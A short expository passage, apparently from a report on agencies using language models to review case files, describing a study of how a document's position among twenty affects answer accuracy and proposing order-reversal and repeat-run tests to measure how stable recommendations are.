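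A fresh prompt does not prevent order effects among the documents within a file. Li and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. Most models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. The gap between the best and worst position averaged 8.0 points for the smallest model and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

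That experiment tested whether a model could find a fact, not how it weighed a medical report against an inconsistent date. An agency could test the weighing directly by running a sample of files through the model twice, with the documents in opposite orders, and counting how often the recommendation changes. It should also run some files twice in the same order, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt is identical.
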